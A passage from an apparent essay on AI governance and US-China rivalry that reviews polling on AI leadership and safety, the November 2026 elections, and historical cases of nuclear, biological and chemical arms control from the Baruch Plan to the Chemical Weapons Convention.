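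RAND, an American research organisation, surveyed 2,000 adults in spring 2025, using its own income and philanthropic gifts. RAND reports in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) that 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and the same share rated their worry about Chinese leadership that high. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China. RAND infers that the worry comes from broader rivalry with China and has little to do with AI itself.

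Yet in the same survey, multinational partnerships and partnerships between government and business were more popular than the US government or private firms as choices to manage and operate very capable AI systems. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, report that more than half of those who chose a specific type of operator picked one of these two. The most common answer overall was "none of the above", so many people had no settled view.

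Respondents who thought it more important to monitor AI were more likely to choose a multinational partnership. Each extra point on the importance scale raised the odds of choosing one over "none of the above" by about 23 percent. People who worried more about China leaned towards the US government or American firms instead. This fits the idea that support for cooperation grows when AI is framed as a shared danger and shrinks when it is framed as a national rivalry, though a survey cannot show which attitude came first. A "multinational partnership" also need not include China, and some respondents may have been thinking of NATO.

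Fear of AI does not always lead people to favour restraint. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) examined attitudes to military AI among 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States. People who saw AI as risky were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Some may think that if AI is dangerous, their own army should have it. A campaign that frightens people about AI without offering a believable way to limit it could therefore strengthen the case for an arms race.

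### Why the question changes the answer

Pew Research Center, a nonprofit funded mainly by the Pew Charitable Trusts, found in June 2026 that 43 percent of Americans thought leadership in AI was extremely or very important, and another 34 percent thought it was somewhat important. RAND's 72 percent is far above the first figure but close to the total of 77 percent. Someone who answers "somewhat important" may well choose 6 or 7 out of 10 on RAND's scale, so the two surveys may have found much the same opinion but counted different answers as support.

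Pew also found that leadership mattered a great deal to 54 percent of Republicans but 34 percent of Democrats, and to 56 percent of people aged 65 or over but 26 percent of those under 30.

Other polls ask people to choose between safety and a lead over China. Change Research, a polling firm with mainly Democratic and progressive clients, published one under its own name. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April preferred stricter rules even if these might give China the lead. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. But a year earlier, the same firm had found majorities for keeping America's lead and for slowing China down.

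All these results can be true at once. Suppose that out of 100 voters, 70 want America to lead, 70 want strict rules, and everyone wants at least one of the two, so 40 want both. Separate polls on leadership and rules would each find 70 percent in favour. If voters had to choose between them, support for rules could be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent, depending on what those 40 chose. They might choose rules if told that America could "potentially" lose its lead, but choose leadership if told that China will control the world's most powerful weapons.

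In March, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) described a poll in which more people supported safeguards and copyright protection than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers whose jobs AI threatens, paid for the poll and had an obvious interest in this result. The poll also doesn't show what people would give up, because someone can like safeguards more than leadership and still refuse to trade one for the other.

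The sentences before a survey question can also affect the answers. In a May 2026 survey of 1,000 people on AI and China, American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank, told respondents that the United States had "opened free trade with China and built a close economic relationship", then asked whether this had been good or bad. About 59 percent said it had been good on balance. An introduction about closed factories would probably have produced a different result. American Compass is critical of trade with China, so this wording didn't help its case. Readers therefore need to check a poll's questions as well as who paid for it.

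### The elections of November 2026

Elections test whether voters act on these opinions. AI companies and investors spent heavily before the congressional elections of November 2026. Leading the Future warned that AI rules would help China, and Meta had two groups of its own, one for California and one for candidates in other states. Groups that wanted stronger safety rules also backed candidates.

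*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis Transformer published after the vote, found that the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well. So a very well-funded campaign that used the China argument did not make candidates who favoured rules unelectable.

The result is not good evidence that voters want cooperation with China. Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, for many reasons, and that would have helped any group that had mostly backed them. Voters who want rules for American companies may also want to beat China, as Change Research found.

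### The missile gap

The Cold War shows what an exaggerated threat can do. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket powerful enough to carry a nuclear warhead to America. In August 1958 American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Journalists and politicians warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy used the claim against the Republicans in his 1960 presidential campaign.

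The missile gap was in America's favour. In September 1961, satellite photographs helped American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The real number was about four, while the United States already had dozens of missiles.

Many of the people who spread the story believed it. Nobody could see inside the Soviet Union well enough to rule it out, and the air force, which would operate many of the new American missiles, gave the highest estimates. President Eisenhower had photographs from spy planes that made him doubt the gap, but he did not want to publish them. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and his propaganda and the American alarm reinforced each other.

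Even after it was corrected, the story helped to produce a more dangerous contest than the one it had described. Kennedy's government went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and many historians think Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for how far behind he was.

Beliefs about AI competition somewhat resemble earlier beliefs about Soviet missiles. Three times as many Americans think China is ahead as think the United States is, although measurements show the United States ahead, and Chinese newspapers readily report that the gap is closing. But outsiders can test published AI models, which they could not do with Soviet missiles. A false belief about those models should therefore be easier to correct than one about a secret project or the intentions of China's leaders.

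### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear war destroys Kansas City and the survivors die slowly of radiation sickness. The film doesn't make clear which side fired first. Like the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, it drew attention to what the war would do to people rather than to who should win.

President Ronald Reagan had watched it at Camp David the month before. He wrote in his diary that it was "very effective" and had left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with Gorbachev that abolished a class of nuclear missiles, and admirers of the film have given it some of the credit.

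The diary is good evidence that the film affected Reagan's feelings, but much weaker evidence that it changed his policy. In the same entry he concluded that America must do everything it could to have a deterrent and to prevent nuclear war. American missiles began to arrive in West Germany within days of the broadcast. Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and that autumn he had other reasons to worry, including a military briefing on America's plans for nuclear war and signs that Soviet leaders feared an attack. The film's director, Nicholas Meyer, has denied the popular story that Reagan later sent him a telegram crediting the film.

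The film seems to have changed the public even less. Researchers who polled Americans before and after the broadcast found little change in their views on arms policy. Zhang and Dafoe's short text about accidental war had only a small effect, and a two-hour film with a very large audience may not have done much better. If *The Day After* mattered, it was probably because the president watched it.

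### How far opinion binds leaders

American AI policy shows that public opinion can have little influence on a government. Lundgren and Tallberg found that Americans, like people in most of the countries they studied, preferred safety to innovation and government rules to self-regulation by companies. They judge that, among the major powers, the United States has the approach least consistent with what people want. Few voters choose a president because of AI, so a president can ignore their views on it with little political risk.

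Public opinion constrains a leader more after a public promise. A president who has told voters that the country that wins at AI will win overall will find it awkward to explain a slowdown. Opponents can quote those words, and allies who believed them may feel betrayed. But a leader with a reputation for toughness is harder to accuse of disloyalty. Reagan could sign a treaty that many conservatives disliked, and Trump may find it easier to make a deal with Xi than a Democrat would.

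Beijing has more control over what its public hears and can use a media campaign to prepare it for a compromise. But Chinese leaders who spend years blaming America for China's difficulties may find it hard to calm the anger they have encouraged. Weiss sees a possible benefit in this, because a government that fears its public's anger has a reason not to stir it up.

The agreement in Shenzhen required little political courage from either leader. People in all nine countries that Jungherr and colleagues studied, including China and the United States, disliked fully autonomous lethal force more than any other military use of AI. A promise to keep humans in military decisions therefore matched public opinion in both countries. A president would find it harder to defend giving up part of America's lead, because he would have to persuade voters that America gained from it even if China did too.

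## What states gave up, and kept, in limiting nuclear weapons

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed to put the dangerous parts of the atomic industry under an international body and then get rid of the bombs. The proposal failed. Later nuclear agreements required less of their signatories, and some of them worked. Governments have since opened many of their files on these agreements, so historians know far more about why leaders signed or refused than anyone yet knows about Shenzhen.

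### The Baruch Plan

The offer began with a report that advisers led by David Lilienthal wrote in March 1946 for a committee under Dean Acheson, then the under secretary of state. According to Y-12, the American weapons plant, the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed that an international authority own all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that bombs need. The report rejected a simple ban policed by inspectors. Under its plan, inspectors would not have to guess the purpose of every mine and reactor, because only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant and any other such plant would be evidence of cheating.

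President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the idea to the United Nations. OSTI's *International Control* explains that the report had left out enforcement so as not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, but Baruch added it. In his speech of 14 June (full text in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he demanded swift punishment for violators and said that no great power could use its UN veto to escape it. He said a country needed "more than words to reassure it" before giving up a winning weapon.

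Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a plan with the steps in the opposite order. The National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from that month, lists his deadlines.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | The authority takes control of dangerous materials and plants, and punishments without a veto come into force | A treaty bans making or using atomic weapons |
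| **Then** | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of those it has | Countries destroy their bombs within three months and pass laws against violations within six |
| **Who is exposed meanwhile** | The Soviet Union, which has no bomb and may not build one | The United States, which has no bombs left and no good way to check on others |

Each side asked the other to make concessions first. Under Baruch's plan, Moscow would have opened its territory and handed over its uranium while the United States kept its bombs. Moscow would then have had to trust Washington to agree that the controls were working. Truman told Baruch that America should not throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini in the Pacific.

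Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, called the Soviet plan "thoroughly disingenuous" in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* and said it obscured the basic issue of inspection. Gromyko replied that the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection and that no country had a right to say "either accept our plan or we will refuse to conclude the convention", according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*.

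The Soviet objection to losing the veto was reasonable. When the twelve-member UN commission voted on Baruch's proposals in December, ten members were in favour and only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. A majority like that could have run the authority and ordered the punishments.

But the Soviet files suggest that a fairer plan would have failed too. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from autumn 1946 between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. One of their scientific advisers had warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject all checking, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. Yet in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never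 have given up his own bomb, and thought Stalin had understood that Truman would not give up America's.

If Gromyko was right that Stalin wanted the bomb whatever the Americans did, the Baruch Plan was not a stag hunt that failed for lack of trust. Neither country gave up anything, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Zaidi and Dafoe studied the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about governing other technologies. They conclude in their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical".

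### The hotline and the test ban

By 1962 four countries had nuclear weapons, and that year they carried out a record 178 tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. Open-air tests scattered radioactive dust around the world. Researchers in St Louis found radioactive strontium in children's milk teeth, and mothers marched against the tests. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war.

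During the crisis, messages between President Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and at the end Khrushchev had his reply read out on Moscow radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline. It cost them almost nothing, and each was safer if the other did not misunderstand it. (An AI incident channel between Washington and Beijing would rest on the same reasoning.)

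A ban on tests was harder, because Washington wanted inspectors to investigate suspicious tremors on Soviet territory. In December 1962 Khrushchev stopped opposing all inspections, but he would allow only two or three a year, and the Americans wanted more. The two sides then left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* reports that the remaining talks, on tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, took 12 days.

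Kennedy argued that the treaty would serve both humanity and the United States. In a speech that June, excerpted by the Carnegie Endowment (2003), he described poisons that wind and water would carry to "the far corners of the globe" and to people not yet born, and said that a test ban would increase American security. When he announced the agreement on television, he called it "safer by far for the United States than an unlimited nuclear arms race". In September, while the Senate was considering the treaty, he spoke in *The President's News Conference* (1963) of what it would do for "all of us who inhabit the earth".

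Kennedy's commitment to arms control seems to have been sincere. Glenn Seaborg, who ran the US Atomic Energy Commission, recalled that after the Cuban missile crisis Kennedy was "more passionately devoted to arms control than any president I have known". But the Atomic Heritage Foundation quotes both Seaborg and the historian Richard Rhodes, who describes a less generous motive. Without tests, countries without advanced weapons would struggle to develop warheads powerful enough for long-range missiles. Kennedy was especially worried about China. He told his negotiator, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would help to stop the Chinese programme, or let America do it, but Khrushchev was not interested. China called the test ban treaty a fraud and tested its first bomb the next year.

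The two powers gave up the tests whose fallout was harming their own children as well as everyone else's, but kept the ones that let them go on improving their weapons. Both carried out more tests after 1963 than before it, nearly all underground. The treaty did little to slow the arms race, but it did a lot for people in countries like Quay, who had been breathing the fallout and had no vote in either country. This benefit was partly luck, since the tests that harmed them were also the easiest to detect and to do without.

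### A bargain between the armed and the unarmed

In March 1963 Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He later raised the figure to as many as 25 (Gard 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

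The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 usually gets much of the credit for limiting nuclear weapons. It recognises only five nuclear powers, the countries that had exploded a bomb before 1967. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections of their nuclear industries. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the five powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

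The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the first drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together, during the Cold War and the Vietnam War, because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union worried most about West Germany. To get the treaty, the United States dropped a plan for a NATO fleet, crewed partly by West Germans, that would have carried nuclear missiles. This was a real concession, but small compared with what the unarmed countries gave up. The superpowers' first drafts did not include a promise to disarm. Mexico and other unarmed countries had to press for one, and it has no deadline.

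India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its officials later called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". The charge is partly supported by the growth in warheads, from about 40,000 worldwide when the treaty opened for signature to about 70,000 by 1986. Cuts since then have reduced the total to an estimated 12,187 in January 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), but Russia and the United States still own most of them.

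The five recognised nuclear powers still defend their position together. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the American, Russian and Chinese delegations criticised one another's arsenals at the treaty's review conference in May 2026, yet all five powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The conference failed, as the previous two had. The immediate cause was a dispute between the United States and Iran, but Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five powers' resistance to talking seriously about disarmament.

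Still, an unfair treaty can be good for nearly everyone. A country without the bomb is safer if its neighbours don't have it either, and few countries could have secured that by themselves. Sweden had worked on a bomb for years before it chose to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It is harder to say how many of the 25 countries Kennedy feared might get the bomb were stopped by the treaty. Some probably never wanted nuclear weapons, and others relied on America's. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for protection, to end secret programmes. So the bomb spread more slowly than Kennedy feared partly because a very powerful state pressured its allies, and no state has that kind of power over China.

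### Gorbachev and the missiles in Europe

All of these cases can be explained without assuming that a leader put humanity above his own country. But Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union from 1985, said that he did. Soviet doctrine had put the interests of the working class first, whereas Gorbachev said that values common to all human beings outranked the interests of any class. In *Perestroika* (1987), he described the survival of humankind as the basis of his "new thinking".

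In December 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Gorbachev also dropped long-standing demands that British and French missiles be counted and that Reagan first accept limits on his planned missile defences. He agreed to give up a newer missile, the SS-23, which Soviet generals said was too short-ranged to fall under the treaty, and he let American inspectors live outside a Soviet missile factory. A government as sensitive to relative gains as Grieco expected states to be would have found these terms very hard to accept.

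A simpler explanation is that the Soviet Union was running out of money. Its economy had almost stopped growing, the military took a huge share of its output, and the price of oil, its main export, collapsed in 1986. *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), by Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, makes this argument, and Gorbachev's words support it. According to notes by his aide Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev told colleagues in October 1986, before a summit with Reagan in Reykjavik, that without compromises they would face an arms race they were bound to lose, because the country was already at the limit of its capabilities.

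The treaty also made the Soviet Union safer. American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could hit Soviet targets within about ten minutes, which left Soviet leaders very little time to tell an attack from a false alarm. Removing them was worth giving up many Soviet missiles that could not reach the United States anyway.

Economic strain is only part of the explanation, though. Robert English, in a 2002 reply to Brooks and Wohlforth, argued that Gorbachev and his advisers had developed their ideas over many years, partly through contact with foreigners, and that other Soviet leaders would have responded differently to the same crisis. Gorbachev's predecessors had also presided over a stagnant economy, yet they walked out of the missile talks in 1983. North Korea has been far poorer than the Soviet Union was in the 1980s and has kept building bombs. Destroying the missiles saved little money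 in itself, since tanks and soldiers cost much more.

Gorbachev also suspended Soviet nuclear tests for about 18 months from August 1985, while the United States kept testing. Sceptics called this propaganda, and it was partly meant to embarrass Washington. But his generals disliked it, and a leader who cared only about the military balance would probably have resumed testing sooner.

Most likely, the money problem made Gorbachev need calmer relations with the West, and his beliefs shaped how far he went to get them. He could see a Soviet gain in concessions that an older Soviet leader would have called surrender. This falls short of a sacrifice for humanity's sake, but it suggests, as Wendt argued, that a leader's beliefs about the other side can make a seemingly impossible deal look sensible.

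Leaders today also know that the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The missile treaty did not cause the breakup, but Gorbachev is associated with both. According to a leaked account of a 2012 speech, Xi told Communist Party officials that the Soviet party had collapsed because its members' convictions had wavered, and that nobody had been man enough to resist. If that is how he remembers Gorbachev, an appeal to follow Gorbachev's example is unlikely to persuade him.

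### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given all of them up. By 1989 it had six finished bombs. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the programme closed soon after he took office that year. The country dismantled the bombs, and in 1991 it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. De Klerk did not tell parliament about the bombs until March 1993.

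F. W. de Klerk explained that the danger to South Africa had passed. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, Namibia was becoming independent, and the Soviet Union no longer seemed a threat. The bombs had become an obstacle to ending South Africa's isolation. Many people suspect that the white government also did not want to leave nuclear weapons to the African National Congress, which was likely to win a free election. De Klerk denied this. Either way, South Africa gave up a weapon it no longer needed and got trade and respectability in exchange. It had no nuclear rival to fear, so its example is of limited relevance to a country that has one.

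### Why nobody has used one since 1945

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, not even governments that were losing, although Baruch told the United Nations that the terror a weapon inspires had never stopped people from using it.

Deterrence may explain why the United States and the Soviet Union never used nuclear weapons on each other, but not why America did not use them against North Vietnam, which had none, or why the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them. Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), argues that peace movements, scientists such as the signers of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, and countries without the bomb built a moral prohibition on using nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. In time, leaders came to see them as different in kind from other bombs, and as something a civilised country does not use.

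American records contain good evidence for this. According to Lilienthal's diary, Truman, who had already used the atomic bomb twice, said in 1948 that it was not a military weapon because it killed women, children and unarmed people. The minutes of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953, during the Korean War, show President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreeing that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons. They plainly did not share this feeling, but they thought other people felt it strongly enough to get in their way.

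Tannenwald's critics reply that self-interest can explain most of these decisions. In Korea and Vietnam there were few good targets, and the Soviet Union might have come to its ally's defence. T. V. Paul prefers to call non-use a tradition, which leaders keep because breaking it would ruin their country's reputation and encourage others to use the bomb too. Scientists who studied the question for the Pentagon in 1967 found that nuclear weapons would gain America little in Vietnam, and warned that American forces would be very vulnerable if the other side obtained some.

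Opinion research also suggests that the taboo may be weak. For *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans how to destroy a terrorist laboratory. About a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when it was no more likely to work than a conventional one, and about half did when it was twice as likely to work. Sagan and Valentino later asked Americans about an imaginary war with Iran, and about 60 percent approved of a nuclear attack that would kill two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers.

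The two explanations overlap. If Eisenhower held back partly because allies and voters would have been horrified, he acted from self-interest, but only because other people had moral beliefs. The taboo could restrain him even if he didn't share it, as long as enough of the people he needed did. Governments could also accept the taboo more easily because they kept their weapons. It restrains the use of nuclear weapons far more than their possession, whereas most people who fear losing control of superintelligence think the danger would begin when someone built it.

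### What is left in 2026

The 1987 missile treaty collapsed in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of testing and deploying a forbidden missile. Russia denied this and made accusations of its own. American officials also complained that the treaty left China free to build as many such missiles as it liked. UIAMP's *The Potential Extension of New START* describes the collapse as part of a longer decline that began when the United States left a treaty on missile defences in 2002.

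That left New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and allowed inspections. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's part in the treaty over American support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the limits, as Isachenkov (2026) recounts in *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*.

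New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in more than half a century. Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year. Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. Trump said he wanted a better treaty, and his officials objected that New START left out Russia's many short-range nuclear weapons and did not cover China.

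This was a relative-gains argument, and it had some merit. If two rivals accept a limit while a third keeps building, both lose ground to the third. SIPRI puts China's arsenal at about 620 warheads and says it is growing faster than any other. But SIPRI calculates that even 1,000 Chinese warheads would be about a quarter of either the Russian or the American stockpile, and China cites that gap as its reason for staying out of disarmament talks. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told senators that refusing Putin's offer could hurt America, because Russia might be able to add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States could.

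Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said in February that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did not exceed them. Nobody is inspecting either side. Axios reported that negotiators had discussed a six-month understanding, which American officials did not confirm. By late September, the Kremlin complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

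Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons together for the first time at Shenzhen on 19 November. In their joint declaration, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the result "useful but woefully insufficient" and notes that in 2022 the same three countries, with Britain and France, had at least named a world without nuclear weapons as their goal.

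The declaration also repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) traces the line to Reagan and Gorbachev, who agreed on it in November 1985. Their negotiators were already meeting in Geneva that year, and the missile treaty followed two years later, but no such negotiations are under way as of December 2026.

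## Biological weapons, chemical weapons and the ozone layer

Gorbachev let American inspectors live outside a Soviet missile factory, but in 1990 and 1991 he repeatedly told American and British leaders that his country had no biological weapons programme. He knew that it had the largest in history. The Soviet Union had promised in 1972 to give up such weapons, in a treaty that provided for no inspectors. States later agreed to get rid of chemical weapons, this time with inspectors, and to phase out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer.

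### Nixon and the 1972 convention

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would stop making biological weapons, and he asked for nothing in return. The army destroyed its stocks over the next three years and gave laboratories to cancer researchers. Nixon said that mankind already carried in its hands "too many of the seeds of its own destruction", which sounds like a leader putting humanity first.

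Nixon's officials had more practical reasons for giving up biological weapons. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, so they can't stop an attack, and the wind may carry them to the wrong people. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack. Biological weapons were also cheap, and if America kept improving them, poorer countries might copy its methods and gain the means to kill millions. So Nixon gave up weapons that his own forces hardly needed and that weaker enemies might have found very useful. He kept the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam.

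Britain had already proposed a treaty against biological weapons. The Soviet Union opposed it until 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It forbids members to develop, make or keep biological weapons. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that American and Soviet negotiators removed on-site checks from the British draft, though other historians say the draft never contained any. The United States had little to lose from a treaty without inspectors, because it had already given up the weapons.

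### The secret Soviet programme

At the end of 1971, as the negotiations were finishing, the Soviet leadership approved a large expansion of its biological weapons programme. Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* says the programme came to employ about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 sites. Many worked for Biopreparat, an organisation that also made medicines and so looked civilian. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready to produce thousands of tons of germs within a year of an order. Scientists altered the genes of anthrax and other bacteria so that antibiotics would not kill them.

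Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, assigns much of the responsibility for the program to the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov. Stalin and Khrushchev had crippled Soviet biology by backing Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up with the West. He reportedly said that the party's Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Several of his former colleagues thought he had no personal interest in weapons.

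The programme's managers also told their scientists that America was still making biological weapons in secret. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured American weapons laboratories that were about to become cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. Until 1971, the FBI and the US Army had used a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret American programme continued. Leitenberg concluded from interviews that this deception did not affect the Soviet decision, but *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the book he wrote with Zilinskas, says it may have strengthened a belief the Soviets already held.

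Wendt hoped that a visible sacrifice could persuade a rival to reconsider. Nixon made a real sacrifice, and the American and foreign press watched the army destroy its weapons, but Soviet officials could still suppose that the work had moved to a university or a drug company. A tour of one laboratory could not have proved them wrong, because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

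In April and May 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory. In 1988 two Soviet doctors came to the United States to explain the meat theory. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon's government to give up biological weapons, was among the American scientists who found it plausible but wanted more evidence.

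Meselson and his team were able to visit the city in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so they worked from gravestones, pathologists' notes, interviews with families and a government list of the dead. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) maps where 66 of the patients, including some who survived, had probably spent their days in the first week of April. It places 57 of them in a narrow strip about four kilometres long that ran south from the military laboratory. Farther along the same line, sheep and cattle had died in six villages, one of them 50 kilometres away.

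The team then looked for a day when the wind had blown along that line. Five of the patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended an army reserve course near the laboratory, starting on Monday, 2 April. That was the only day between the start of the course and the first illnesses when the wind blew in the right direction. Anthrax spores evidently escaped from the laboratory into the air that day.

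This detective work was impressive, but it came 15 years after the outbreak. The United States had voiced its suspicions in 1980, and Moscow had denied them. Other governments had no right to inspect the laboratory, so they could not prove a violation even after dozens of people had died.

### What the cheating gained

By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 germs or toxins, along with ways of delivering them. According to Leitenberg, its bombers could not have carried these weapons to any part of the United States except Alaska, and there is no evidence that it ever had a germ warhead for a long-range missile. The likely targets were in Europe and China, and Soviet nuclear missiles could already destroy them. Historians still do not know what Soviet leaders meant to do with the weapons.

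The Soviet Union spent a great deal of money and killed some of its own citizens for weapons that did not change the balance of power. It might have killed enormous numbers of people with them in a war, but the United States could have answered with nuclear weapons. Keeping its promise hardly made the United States less safe. The Soviet programme mainly benefited the scientists and officers who ran it, who got laboratories, salaries and promotions.

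The secret began to come out in October 1989, when the director of a Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. American and British officials pressed Soviet leaders about it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Soviet documents prove that Gorbachev knew about the programme, and Smithson writes that in the winter of 1987 he had approved a billion-dollar plan to develop new agents and build more factories. Leitenberg points out that military officials regularly lied to Gorbachev and that his country was falling apart. Even so, his conduct is hard to reconcile with his public statement that human survival came before class interest.

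In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme and promised to end it. Russia has never opened three of its military laboratories to foreign inspectors, and it later went back to denying that the Soviet Union had made such weapons.

Inspectors can find a biological weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors forced Iraq to admit to one that it had hidden among ordinary laboratories. But Iraq had just lost a war and could not easily refuse them entry. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft agreement to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that the checks would miss cheats and expose American companies' secrets.

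### Chemical weapons

After gas killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned using chemical and biological weapons in war, but not making or storing them. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* explains that the Soviet Union treated the protocol as a promise not to use these weapons first. Many other members did the same. In 1938 a Soviet marshal announced that his country was "fully prepared" to use both kinds of weapon on an aggressor's soil.

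The main armies in Europe did not use gas against each other in the Second World War, probably because they feared retaliation at least as much as they respected the law. Italy had used it in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against enemies who could not retaliate in kind. Iraq gassed Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, also bans possession. Members must declare their weapons and destroy them under international supervision. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, or OPCW, keeps inspectors at each destruction plant to watch the work through cameras and check the records. It also inspects ordinary chemical factories. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

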